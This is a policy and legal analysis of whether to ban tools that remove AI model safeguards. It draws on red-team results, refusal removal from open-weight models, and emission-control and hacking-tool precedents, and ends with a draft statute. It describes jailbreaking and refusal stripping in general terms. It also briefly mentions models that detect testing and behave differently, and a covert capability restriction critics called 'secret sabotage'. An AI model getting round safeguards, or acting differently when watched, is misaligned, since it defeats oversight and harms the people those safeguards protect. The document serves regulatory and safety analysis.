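Repairs can also be quick. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. With the separate filters switched off, one version rarely refused test requests for help evading screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and had received updated versions to test by 6 November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the updated version refused every such request even without the filters. Versions with all the safeguards in place had refused throughout, so the filters would have made up for the weak training if nobody had noticed it.

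### Open-weight models

A developer loses these options when it publishes the weights. AISI's trends report says that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, and that the developer cannot repair a weakness in copies it no longer hosts. Ordinary software for adapting a model to a company's documents or another language can also remove refusals, and sometimes weakens them by accident.

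Some open-weight models have hardly any refusals to remove. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely interfered when the institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past those refusals without altering the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Someone who wants GLM-5.2 for such tasks does not need a removal tool.

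A model's large size makes its safeguards somewhat harder to remove. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people would have to rent machines to retrain it. They wouldn't need to retrain it if somebody else shared or hosted an altered copy. Running costs are low. One attempt at AISI's long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far as the other two.

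### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because refusals are so easy to remove, some researchers have tried to build open-weight models with little knowledge of dangerous subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The team then simulated an attack by retraining the finished models on the kind of text it had filtered out. The models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments). The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

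Other defences modify a model after its main training to make dangerous abilities harder to bring out or restore. In the same experiments, filtering outperformed existing defences of this kind by more than a factor of ten. AISI has seen only limited progress in protecting open-weight models, even in exploratory academic work. It reports early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective filtering can be in practice.

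The team also reported that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool, so an attacker who has the right papers can still get help understanding them. The team's models were small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. Filtering is probably harder to apply to hacking than to biological weapons, because programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

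*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot instead measured and deliberately reduced its new model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, before releasing the weights. How much protection this gives depends on how easily somebody can train the ability back in.

Both approaches raise a problem for a tool ban. Teaching a filtered model about pathogens does not remove a refusal, and it uses the same software as teaching the model tax law. If filtering works, attackers will need dangerous documents more than a special program.

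### How far open-weight models lag

Any benefit a ban has for hosted models shrinks once an open-weight model can do the same things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

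The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch AI analysis, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. That was in October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

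So even a ban that stopped every jailbreak of a hosted model might keep a new capability from attackers for only three to seven months. Defenders could use that time to repair software, but the ban could not recall models that people have already downloaded. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that one such model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which become public before users receive them, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

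These estimates are rough because they count from the day a closed model became public, although its developer may have had it for months. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. The estimates describe the past, and AISI cautions that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will match those two. If open-weight models took two years to do so, protecting the hosted models would be worth much more.

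### Lawful reasons to change refusals

A ban would also affect people who have good reasons to weaken, remove or adjust a model's refusals:

- **Testing.** SecureBio used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards to measure what the model could do. AISI has a team whose safety research sometimes requires access to a model's weights.
- **Needless refusals.** On 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37% of the harmless or borderline biology questions in SecureBio's test. A week later it answered 57%, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones.
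- **Specialist work.** SecureBio thinks verified researchers should have access to some risky biology that general users should not. Security teams likewise take malicious software apart to see how it works, and reverse engineering was the subject on which DeepSeek V4-Pro refused most often.
- **Content moderation.** A company that sorts reports of threats or sexual abuse needs a model that will read and label the material instead of declining to discuss it.
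- **Stricter rules.** A school might retrain a model to refuse more than its developer intended, using the same software that could make it refuse less.

Providers can meet many of these needs for hosted models. Anthropic reduced needless refusals itself, and OpenAI supplied the versions that SecureBio tested. Users of open-weight models generally have to make such changes themselves, so a ban on the software would hinder them more.

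### Who needs a special tool?

A specialized tool should make the most difference against a well-defended hosted model. Most people in Gray Swan's competition could not break a single safeguard, and FAR.AI's program failed to find a universal jailbreak for two of its four models. If somebody sold a reliable jailbreaking service for those models, shutting it down would leave many customers without an easy substitute, at least for a while. An attacker may need only public material and some patience to jailbreak a poorly defended hosted model.

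For open-weight models, a special tool mostly makes removing safeguards easier. It may let a person without technical training do what a programmer could do with ordinary software, which would matter for impulsive or unskilled users. It adds little for a programmer, and nothing for a person who chooses a model that already complies with harmful requests or downloads a copy with the safeguards removed. A tool ban would therefore help more with hosted models, whose providers already have other ways to respond, than with open-weight models, whose developers have almost none.

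### Laboratory results and real offenders

The tests measure what an attacker could do, not what offenders choose to do. Gray Swan's participants were competing for prizes and did not risk arrest. FAR.AI thinks an attacker who is refused by one model will probably try several others. That seems right for a determined criminal, but the tests did not measure it, and a teenager acting on impulse might stop at the first refusal.

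A successful jailbreak also doesn't mean that the attacker got useful help. AISI recorded whether a model complied, but not whether its answer was accurate or whether a novice could have followed it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), by Stephen Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, reviews such tests, focusing on how far their measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so refusal rates measured in a laboratory may not hold in ordinary use.

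Some evidence suggests that offenders buy tools. Underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill needed for cyber attacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the 2026 edition of Bengio's review. The sellers would be natural targets for a ban, but the release gives no figures on how many buyers could have carried out attacks without the tools. Better figures may be hard to get for open-weight models because their misuse is harder to trace, as IISD notes in its summary of the same review.

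## Other laws against tools that defeat a safeguard

The American ban on parts that defeat vehicle emission controls is a closer precedent for a ban on tools that remove AI safeguards than section 1201 is. A diesel truck's emission controls protect everyone who breathes its exhaust, but the owner pays to maintain them and may want to remove them. AI safeguards similarly protect other people while burdening the user. Laws on hacking tools and hidden microphones are less close precedents, but their drafters also had to separate criminals' tools from products that professionals need.

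### Parts that defeat emission controls

A modern diesel pickup limits its pollution with filters, catalysts and the software that runs the engine. A diagnostic system monitors these parts and turns on the "check engine" light when one fails. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the pollution rules, and its report *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) describes the products that undo these controls. The most common are "tunes", files that reprogram the engine, and the devices that install them. A "delete tune" lets the truck run without a warning light after the filter and catalysts are removed. Owners make these changes to avoid repair bills, gain power or save fuel.

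The Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's required emission controls after the vehicle is sold. It also prohibits making, selling, offering or installing a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" a required control, and the person "knows or should know" that the part is on sale for that use or that people use it that way.

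This test depends only on whether the part has the forbidden effect and the seller should have known, whereas section 1201's design test depends on the maker's aim. In 1987 Julian Morris, who represented parts manufacturers, told a House subcommittee that his members could not judge whether tampering was a principal use of a part that also had legitimate uses. He asked that the law require specific intent. Congress deliberately left that requirement out when it enacted the ban in 1990.

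The ban protects only controls that a manufacturer installed to comply with federal rules. A manufacturer has to describe those controls to EPA and obtain a certificate before selling a new vehicle model, so a court can find out what the safeguard was and how the vehicle worked before anyone changed it. American law has no such certificate for an AI model's refusals. A drafter who borrowed the Clean Air Act's wording would still have to define which AI safeguards count and what baseline a modified model should be compared with.

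### EZ Lynk and the meaning of "a principal effect"

The government's March 2021 lawsuit against EZ Lynk tested how the wording applies to a product with many uses. EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a vehicle's diagnostic port and connects through a phone app to the company's online storage. Owners could use it to diagnose faults or install tunes. Other companies wrote the tunes, and many were delete tunes.

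In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the government had adequately alleged a violation. EZ Lynk had argued that its system did not affect emissions until a customer added someone else's tune, but the court looked at what happened when customers used the system. In its complaint, the government cited hundreds of online posts about using the system to delete emission controls, and more than 50 advertisements in over 20 states for trucks altered that way, all from three months of 2017. It also alleged that one founder's repair business had sold the system bundled with delete tunes.

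Under this reading, "a principal effect" could be one of several, so the government didn't have to show that customers mainly used the product for tampering. The complaint survived a motion to dismiss without stating what share of the posts on EZ Lynk's forum concerned tampering, but a trial would have needed better evidence.

Knowledge was easier to establish because EZ Lynk's support staff had allegedly helped customers on the forum get delete tunes working, and the law treats an employer as knowing what its employees learn on the job.

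This test would put software for retraining AI models at legal risk. Suppose a free program has 100,000 users. Most use it to teach models new subjects, but 20,000 use it to remove refusals. A court could find that removing refusals was a principal effect of the program, which would then be illegal despite its lawful uses. The program's legal status could also change from one year to the next without any change to the program itself. The court said that a reprogramming tool remains lawful if defeating emission controls is not one of its principal effects, but that helps developers only if they can predict what users will do.

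EZ Lynk also invoked section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. A trial judge had dismissed the case on that basis because outsiders wrote the tunes. The appeals court reversed because EZ Lynk had allegedly worked with two makers of delete tunes before launch, which could amount to helping create the tunes. In a separate case, according to Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025), a court held that eBay was not the seller of defeat devices its users had listed, and that section 230 protected it. The government later abandoned its appeal.

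A website that only stores altered AI models uploaded by strangers could cite the eBay decision, but one that helped the uploaders remove refusals would look more like EZ Lynk. If Congress wanted an AI ban to reach sites that only store models, it would have to address section 230 explicitly.

No court decided whether EZ Lynk had broken the law. Pickup Truck Talk's *DOJ Drops EZ Lynk Diesel Tuner Lawsuit After 5-Year Legal Fight* (2026) reports that the two sides ended the case with a joint filing on 10 July 2026. Earlier that year the government had demanded customer records from Apple, Google, Amazon and Walmart that could have identified more than 100,000 people, including owners who never altered their emission controls. An effects test predictably leads to demands like this, because the enforcer has to prove what customers did with the product. People who retrain AI models at home would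 have the same reason to worry about their privacy.

### Repairs and replacement parts

Mechanics often have to disconnect an emission control to fix something else. The U.S. Code permits this if the control works properly afterwards. It also permits changes to convert a vehicle to a clean alternative fuel, if the vehicle still meets the standard when running on that fuel.

EPA also has a more flexible rule for parts that differ from the originals. Since 1974 it has not treated a repair as tampering if the person had a "reasonable basis" for knowing that it wouldn't worsen emissions. A policy from November 2020 lists ways to show this, including laboratory tests, certification by EPA or California, and restoring the vehicle's original configuration. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) notes that the policy excludes the diagnostic system, so EPA may act against a change to that system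 even if the change doesn't increase pollution.

This is a useful template for software that weakens refusals by accident. A company that sells a retraining service could test the model before and after retraining, and keep the results as proof that the model still refuses the most dangerous requests. A truck either meets a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides or doesn't, but measurements of refusals depend heavily on which prompts the tester chooses and how many times the tester tries.

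The choice of certifier can itself become a political dispute. In a memorandum of 29 June 2026, the president called California's process for approving parts slow and costly, and objected that it left decisions about federal compliance to a state. A spokesperson for California said the average wait was 90 days. Two days after the memorandum, EPA accepted a testing programme run by the Specialty Equipment Market Association, which represents makers of aftermarket parts. An industry-run programme may be quicker, but the association's members have an interest in getting products approved.

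### How many trucks?

EPA staff estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, roughly 15% of those originally certified with controls. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides, about as much pollution as nine million additional pickups with working controls.

The figure comes from the sales records of 26 companies. The staff counted one truck for every tune sold, because makers of delete tunes usually lock each copy to one vehicle. They warned that the figure was not an estimate of tampering nationwide, since it left out sellers EPA had not investigated and trucks whose owners had altered the software but kept the filters. On an agency podcast, EPA (2023) relayed one staff member's estimate, closer to an informed guess than a measurement, that the true rate could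 be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks.

The tool ban had been law since 1990, but hundreds of thousands of people still got the tools. The ban may have stopped others. Tampering might have been far more common if dealers could have offered a delete tune with every new truck, but there is no comparison group to measure the difference.

Tampering was much less common in California than in other states, however. *Takeaways from America's Diesel Pickup Pollution Disaster* (Komanoff, 2020) calculated from EPA's data that 27 of every 1,000 diesel pickups in California had lost their emissions controls, against 158 per 1,000 in the other states. The federal ban on defeat devices is the same everywhere, but California also requires approval for many aftermarket parts and regular smog checks for diesel pickups. Other differences, such as who buys pickups and what they use them for, could explain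 some of the gap, but the most natural reading is that a tool ban works much better when somebody later inspects the product.

The provider of a hosted AI model can run something like a smog check, because it can see what the model is being asked to do, but nobody inspects a model running on a private computer. Even a count as imperfect as EPA's would be impossible for most AI tools, because a free program has no sales records and isn't locked to one model.

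### Penalties and the retreat of 2025 and 2026

Enforcement against parts makers became a priority during President Trump's first term. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* page lists 172 civil cases from fiscal 2020 to 2023, with penalties totaling $55.5 million, or about $323,000 per case. Seventeen criminal cases over the same period led to a combined 54 months in prison. EPA concentrated on manufacturers, sellers and repair shops, and mostly left individual truck owners to the states.

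The Justice Department's May 2026 complaint, *United States of America v. KX Wheels* (2026), puts the statutory maximum at $5,911 per part. Large sellers have paid much less. According to Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices. He and his company faced $10 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, or at most $40 per device. Matt Geouge sold over 14,000 devices, continuing after EPA warned him in 2015, and his civil penalty was $1.3 million, or about $93 per device. A remote tuning business could charge up to $4,500 per truck, according to Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern*. Fines on this scale would therefore have been a tolerable business expense, but the threat of prison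 was harder to treat as one.

That threat had a weak legal basis. The ban on defeat devices carries civil penalties. Prosecutors brought criminal charges under a separate provision, which prohibits tampering with a "monitoring device or method" required under the Act, and they treated a truck's diagnostic system as such a device. In 2025 Tracy Coiteux, a repair shop owner appealing her conviction, argued that this provision did not cover the diagnostic software because the Act did not require anyone to maintain it.

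No appeals court had ruled on the argument when the Justice Department adopted it. On 21 January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no more. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations, and that EPA's career lawyers disagreed with the legal theory behind it. The department publicly cited efficient use of resources and "overcriminalization", as quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026).

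Trump had already pardoned one diesel mechanic, Troy Lake, in November 2025. On 3 July 2026 he pardoned nine more people, including Rudolf and Geouge, and described their offence as "fixing their car". Rudolf's company, Rudy's Performance Parts, had been released from its remaining criminal fines and probation that March. The June memorandum also told EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles. This changed little because EPA rarely pursued such people.

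Civil enforcement continues. A May 2026 complaint accused a Canadian business, KX Wheels, of selling defeat devices to American customers. The statute is also unchanged, so a later administration could revive the criminal cases if courts accept the older reading.

The episode has two lessons for anyone drafting an AI ban. Congress should state in the ban itself whether a violation is a crime, so that prosecutors don't depend on a provision written for something else. And if only the federal government can enforce the ban, its effect will depend on how much the current administration wants to enforce it. Section 1201 has survived several changes of government partly because film studios and game companies can sue without the government's approval. Letting state attorneys general enforce an AI law could give it some of the same durability, and California's record on pickups suggests that states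 can achieve a good deal.

### Hacking tools

Criminals and security testers can use the same software to break into a computer. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, addresses this problem. It requires countries that join to criminalise producing, selling, importing or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to a computer. The person must also act intentionally and without right, and must intend that somebody use the tool for such an offence. Article 6 expressly excludes tools for authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

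A prosecutor therefore has to prove something about both the tool and the person's intent. This protects researchers better than section 1201 does, since a working attack program is lawful if its author means it for authorised tests. Such a law is also harder to enforce against someone who posts a program online without saying what it is for.

Article 6 also treats stolen passwords and access codes as tools. Countries may opt out of most of the article, but not the part about selling or distributing them. A similar clause in an AI law would avoid the argument that using a genuine but stolen credential is not circumvention. That argument could weaken Microsoft's case against Storm-2139.

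Britain went further in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, in force since 2008. It bans making, adapting, supplying or offering any "article", including a program, with the intention that it be used to commit or help commit a computer offence. A supplier without that intention is also guilty if he believes the article is "likely" to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

Security professionals objected to the word "likely", because anyone who publishes a popular network scanner knows that some criminals will download it. The Act has no exception for testing. Prosecutors have guidance that partly fills this gap. Under it, they should consider whether the author wrote the program solely for crime, whether shops sell it openly and how widely people use it for lawful purposes. The guidance is sensible, but a researcher who relies on it still depends on the prosecutor's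 judgment.

The British offence has led to convictions of people who ran businesses. Goncalo Esteves sold software that hid malicious programs from antivirus products, and ran a website where customers could check whether it worked. A judge jailed him for two years in 2018 for computer misuse and money laundering. His products are perhaps the closest in this group to a jailbreak service, since they were useful only for getting past someone else's filter. The police could find him because he had customers, a payment system and a home in Essex.

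Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, added in 2007, makes it a crime to prepare for an offence by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose "purpose" is to spy on or intercept data. Many security testers feared that this wording covered their everyday tools. The developer of KisMAC, a program for examining wireless networks, gave up the project and blamed the new law.

In May 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints from the head of a security company, a university lecturer and a computer user, because their activities did not put them at risk of prosecution under the section. The court held that the section covers a program only if its author wrote or modified it with the aim of committing such offences, and only if that aim is outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or the way the author sells it. Dual-use tools therefore fall outside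 the section, even if they are especially suitable for crime. The court added that a tester who obtains malicious software to check a client's defences does not commit the offence, because the tester is not preparing a crime.

This is the clearest protection for dual-use tools in any of these laws, though testers waited almost two years for it. An AI statute could include the same rule from the start. But the rule would not cover a general retraining program that thousands of people use to remove refusals, while the Clean Air Act's test might.

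All three hacking laws also depend on an underlying crime. Breaking into another person's computer is illegal, so lawmakers could define the tool by that use. But removing the refusals from a model on one's own computer is usually not a crime. An AI law would have to make it a crime or define the tool by something else.

### Devices for secret interception

In 1968, Congress made it a crime under 18 U.S.C. 2512 to make, possess, sell or advertise a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The person must act intentionally, and must know or have reason to know that the device's design makes it primarily useful for that purpose. The maximum sentence is five years. The section exempts communications companies, and government bodies and their contractors, when they act in the normal course of their work.

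The ban's scope depends largely on the word "surreptitious". An ordinary microphone can record a private conversation, but it is not primarily useful for doing so in secret. A 1968 Senate report gave the example of a transmitter disguised as the olive in a martini, whose shape made its purpose fairly obvious. Courts can usually decide whether the ban covers a device by examining it, without investigating the seller's intent or how customers use it.

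Such laws have worked against software too, at least when the seller advertised it. Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid a $500,000 fine for selling StealthGenie, a phone app that let customers secretly monitor someone else's calls and messages. A program that only strips refusals from a model would fit a "primarily useful" test about as well as StealthGenie. A general retraining program would fall outside the test, and so would jailbreak prompts that a company uses mostly to test its own chatbot, unless a court considered only what the prompts can do.

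Section 2512 bans mere possession, which section 1201 and the Clean Air Act do not. Banning possession makes physical transmitters easier to seize, but a similar ban on AI tools would make an offender of anyone who downloaded a file out of curiosity, with no obvious gain in safety.

### Software for abuse images and fake nudes

Some recent laws and proposals target AI tools directly and define them by their output. In February 2025 the British government introduced a Crime and Policing Bill that would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer an AI tool for creating images of child sexual abuse. The bill covered anything "made or adapted" for that use and set a maximum sentence of five years. An altered model could therefore be illegal in itself, whatever program its maker used to alter it. A general image model that could also produce such images would not meet the definition.

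A developer who tests whether a model will produce abuse images may commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection bodies carry out such tests under conditions. Authorising named organisations suits this subject because the output is illegal to possess. It would suit jailbreak research less well, since students and volunteers do much of that work and would not be authorised.

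The British government also announced in December 2025 that it would ban creating and supplying "nudification" software, which turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The next month it said it would do so through the same bill. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove those images, but it does not ban the software.

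The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, did not list nudification among its prohibited practices. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Its text exempted systems with effective safety measures against such images. Under that exception, a general image generator is lawful with the safeguard and could become unlawful without it. The exception would work for hosted services, whose operators can show regulators what protection they use. An open-weight model might qualify when it is released, but a user could remove its safeguards soon afterward on their own computer.

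These measures date only from 2025 and 2026, so for now their wording is more useful than any record of enforcement. They also deal with output that is wrong in nearly every setting. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw are different, because a hospital's security team may need the same ones as an attacker.

### Altered models and missing labels

The AI Act addresses the removal of other safeguards by placing duties on model providers, not by banning removal tools. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did not include a ban on removal tools either. It would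 have placed its main duties on developers of very large models, including responsibility for some altered versions.

China bans tools that remove a different AI safeguard, the label on AI-generated content. Rules in force since September 2025 require these labels, and article 10 forbids people to maliciously delete, alter or hide them or to provide others with tools or services for doing so. This closely resembles section 1201, which also bans both the act and the tools. However, a label is much easier to define than a refusal because it is either in the file or missing, and the word "maliciously" is enough to separate most legitimate removals from illegitimate ones.

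### Four ways to define the tool

A drafter can combine these approaches. The Budapest Convention requires both that the tool be designed for crime and that the defendant intend it to be used for crime, while section 2512 depends on both the device's design and what the seller had reason to know. Each added element protects more lawful users but gives the enforcer more to prove.

| Basis of the ban | Existing example | What the enforcer has to show | Main difficulty with AI tools |
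|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Germany's section 202c, as the constitutional court reads it | The author built or modified the tool for the forbidden use, and this is outwardly visible | Misses general retraining software, however many people use it to remove refusals |
| Principal effect | Clean Air Act | Defeating the safeguard is a main result of using the product, and the seller knew or should have known | Lawful software can become unlawful when its users change, and proof may require their records |
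| Intent or belief | Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act | The supplier meant the tool for an offence or believed such use was likely | Researchers who publish an attack often expect some misuse, while anonymous suppliers can keep quiet about their aims |
| Harmful output | Britain's proposed offence on abuse-image tools | Somebody made or adapted the tool to produce a listed kind of output | A tool that removes all refusals is not aimed at any particular output |

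## A draft ban for AI safeguards, applied to six examples

Drafting a ban and applying it to particular products is one way to judge whether Congress could ban tools that remove AI safeguards. The clause below is an illustration that borrows from section 1201 and from the laws on emission controls and hacking tools. No legislature, agency or campaign group has proposed it.

1. Nobody may supply a tool or service to others if its maker designed or adapted it primarily to defeat a protected safeguard, or if the supplier markets it for that use. The supplier must know that it can defeat such a safeguard.
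2. Courts shall judge design by a tool's features and documentation. If users can run one part of a product by itself, courts shall judge that part separately. A tool that removes all refusals counts, even if most of them concern other subjects.
3. A protected safeguard is a technical measure, including an account check, that limits an AI model's help with a listed harm and works without the user's cooperation. Its developer or provider must have declared it publicly.
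4. The listed harms are making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; making ransomware or other destructive software, or sabotaging power, water or medical systems; and making sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent.
5. To defeat a safeguard is to get a model, by any method, to give help with a listed harm that the safeguard would otherwise have prevented. Using a genuine password or key without permission is one such method.
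6. The ban does not apply to (a) openly published text other than software; (b) tools supplied to identified people for good-faith research or testing; (c) good-faith testing tools that leave a model's weights unchanged, if the supplier publishes them at least 90 days after informing the affected providers; or (d) tools for a hosted model, supplied with the provider's permission.
7. Only the federal government and state attorneys general may enforce the ban, through court orders and civil penalties.

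### Which safeguards to protect

Developers restrict their models for many reasons, and a ban that protected every restriction would give company policy the force of federal law. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one of its safeguards quietly weakened the model's answers to people doing advanced AI development. Critics found the restriction in a 319-page document and called it "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised within about a day and made the restriction visible to users. A ban that protected all safeguards would have made a program for getting around this one illegal.

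The draft therefore protects only safeguards against listed harms. It lists kinds of help rather than setting a threshold of damage, because the seller of a tool usually can't know how much damage a customer will do. Damage thresholds suit a law about a developer's precautions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill on frontier models, would define "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in certain ways. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, Anthropic suggested a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

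Hacking is the hardest subject to list. Anthropic separates work that mostly helps attackers, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a water system, from work that security professionals also do every day, such as writing exploits. The draft lists only the first group, so a tool that unlocked a model's ability to write exploits would stay lawful. That is a serious gap, but including exploits would bring much of the security industry's ordinary work under the ban.

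Filters also block many harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Under paragraph 5, a tool that unblocks only the harmless requests doesn't defeat the safeguard. A nurse could lawfully get a tool that unblocks questions about drug doses, if it leaves the protection against nerve agents in place.

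Like section 1201, the draft does not require a safeguard to be strong. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

Toolmakers can learn what the law covers if developers publicly declare their safeguards, much as an emissions certificate records a vehicle's original controls. Large developers might do this in documents they already have to publish under the safety framework laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. But a developer that wanted its users to be free to remove refusals could declare nothing, and a tool ban cannot correct that.

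### Conduct, purpose and knowledge

The draft bans supplying tools but not building, owning or using them. Section 1201's ban on manufacture puts researchers at legal risk for programs they write for their own experiments, and the authorities would rarely learn of such programs anyway. The drawback is that a company could remove the refusals from a model for its own use without breaking this law.

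The draft keeps two of section 1201's three purpose tests and omits the third, the commercial-use test, because so much of the relevant software is free. The rule about separate parts follows the reasoning about separable functions in the Sima case, and it stops sellers from hiding a banned function inside a useful product.

The government has to prove that a supplier knew the tool could defeat a protected safeguard, but not that the supplier wanted anyone to build a weapon. Knowledge alone is not enough for liability. People who maintain general software for adapting models usually know that some users remove refusals with it, but they would not be liable unless they designed or marketed it for that purpose.

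### Exceptions and enforcement

The research exceptions depend on how long a published tool would keep working. After 90 days, the provider of a hosted model has probably had time to block an attack. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new filter against a reported jailbreak in less than three weeks. Software that strips refusals from a downloaded model would still work on that model ten years later, so researchers could share it only with people they can identify. This would also hinder honest work, because a student with no contacts in the field would have to ask for code that anyone can now download.

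A provider's permission counts for a hosted model because the provider can monitor the tests and stop them. A licence to modify a downloaded model does not count because the people the safeguard protects never agreed to it.

Letting both the states and the federal government enforce the ban should help it survive a change of administration. Violations are civil, and courts could set higher penalties for more dangerous tools. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It rates how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every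 scanner detects it. Because ratings can change over time, the scale would be a poor way to define an illegal tool, but it could help a judge set a penalty.

### Verdicts on the six examples

| Example | Verdict | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service combining stolen accounts with filter evasion | Banned | Unauthorised use of a genuine key counts as defeating a safeguard |
| Program that only strips refusals from open-weight models | Banned, except for supply to identified researchers | Primary design |
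| General library for adapting models | Lawful | Primary design |
| Safety-testing suite | Lawful | Research exception |
| Published list of jailbreak prompts | Lawful | Exception for text |
| Altered model offered for download | Probably lawful | The ban covers tools and services, not models |

The paid service resembles the one Microsoft accuses Storm-2139 of running. Under section 1201, the sellers could argue that a stolen key is still a valid key. Wording from the US Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), a bill against foreign companies that copy closed American models, would close this gap. The bill covers copying through "fraudulent, misrepresented, or unauthorized credentials". The draft would still apply only if the service enabled a listed harm, such as sexual images of celebrities. A service that made only pictures of cartoon characters would not be covered, though stealing the accounts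 would remain illegal under the computer intrusion law.

The refusal-stripping program's author might say it was meant to fix needless refusals. Some people would use it for that, but removing refusals about nerve agents goes far beyond that purpose. Someone who wrote a narrower program could use before-and-after tests to show that the important refusals remained. Even the broader program would be lawful if none of the models it works on had a declared safeguard.

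The general library can remove refusals too, but nobody designed it primarily for that. The verdict would change if its maintainers added a ready-made setting for removing refusals, because users could run that part by itself. It would also change if the documentation recommended the library for that purpose.

Testing suites are an established product. A standards group published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) in October. If a court judged a suite's working attacks separately, it might find that they exist to defeat safeguards, so the research exception is essential. A suite's publisher would need to record when each provider learned of a new attack, which a standards group could manage but a graduate student would find tedious.

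A list of prompts might help an unskilled person more than any program, since the reader only has to copy and paste. The draft exempts openly published lists because of the free-speech problem, but not a subscription service that sends customers a new prompt whenever a provider blocks the old one.

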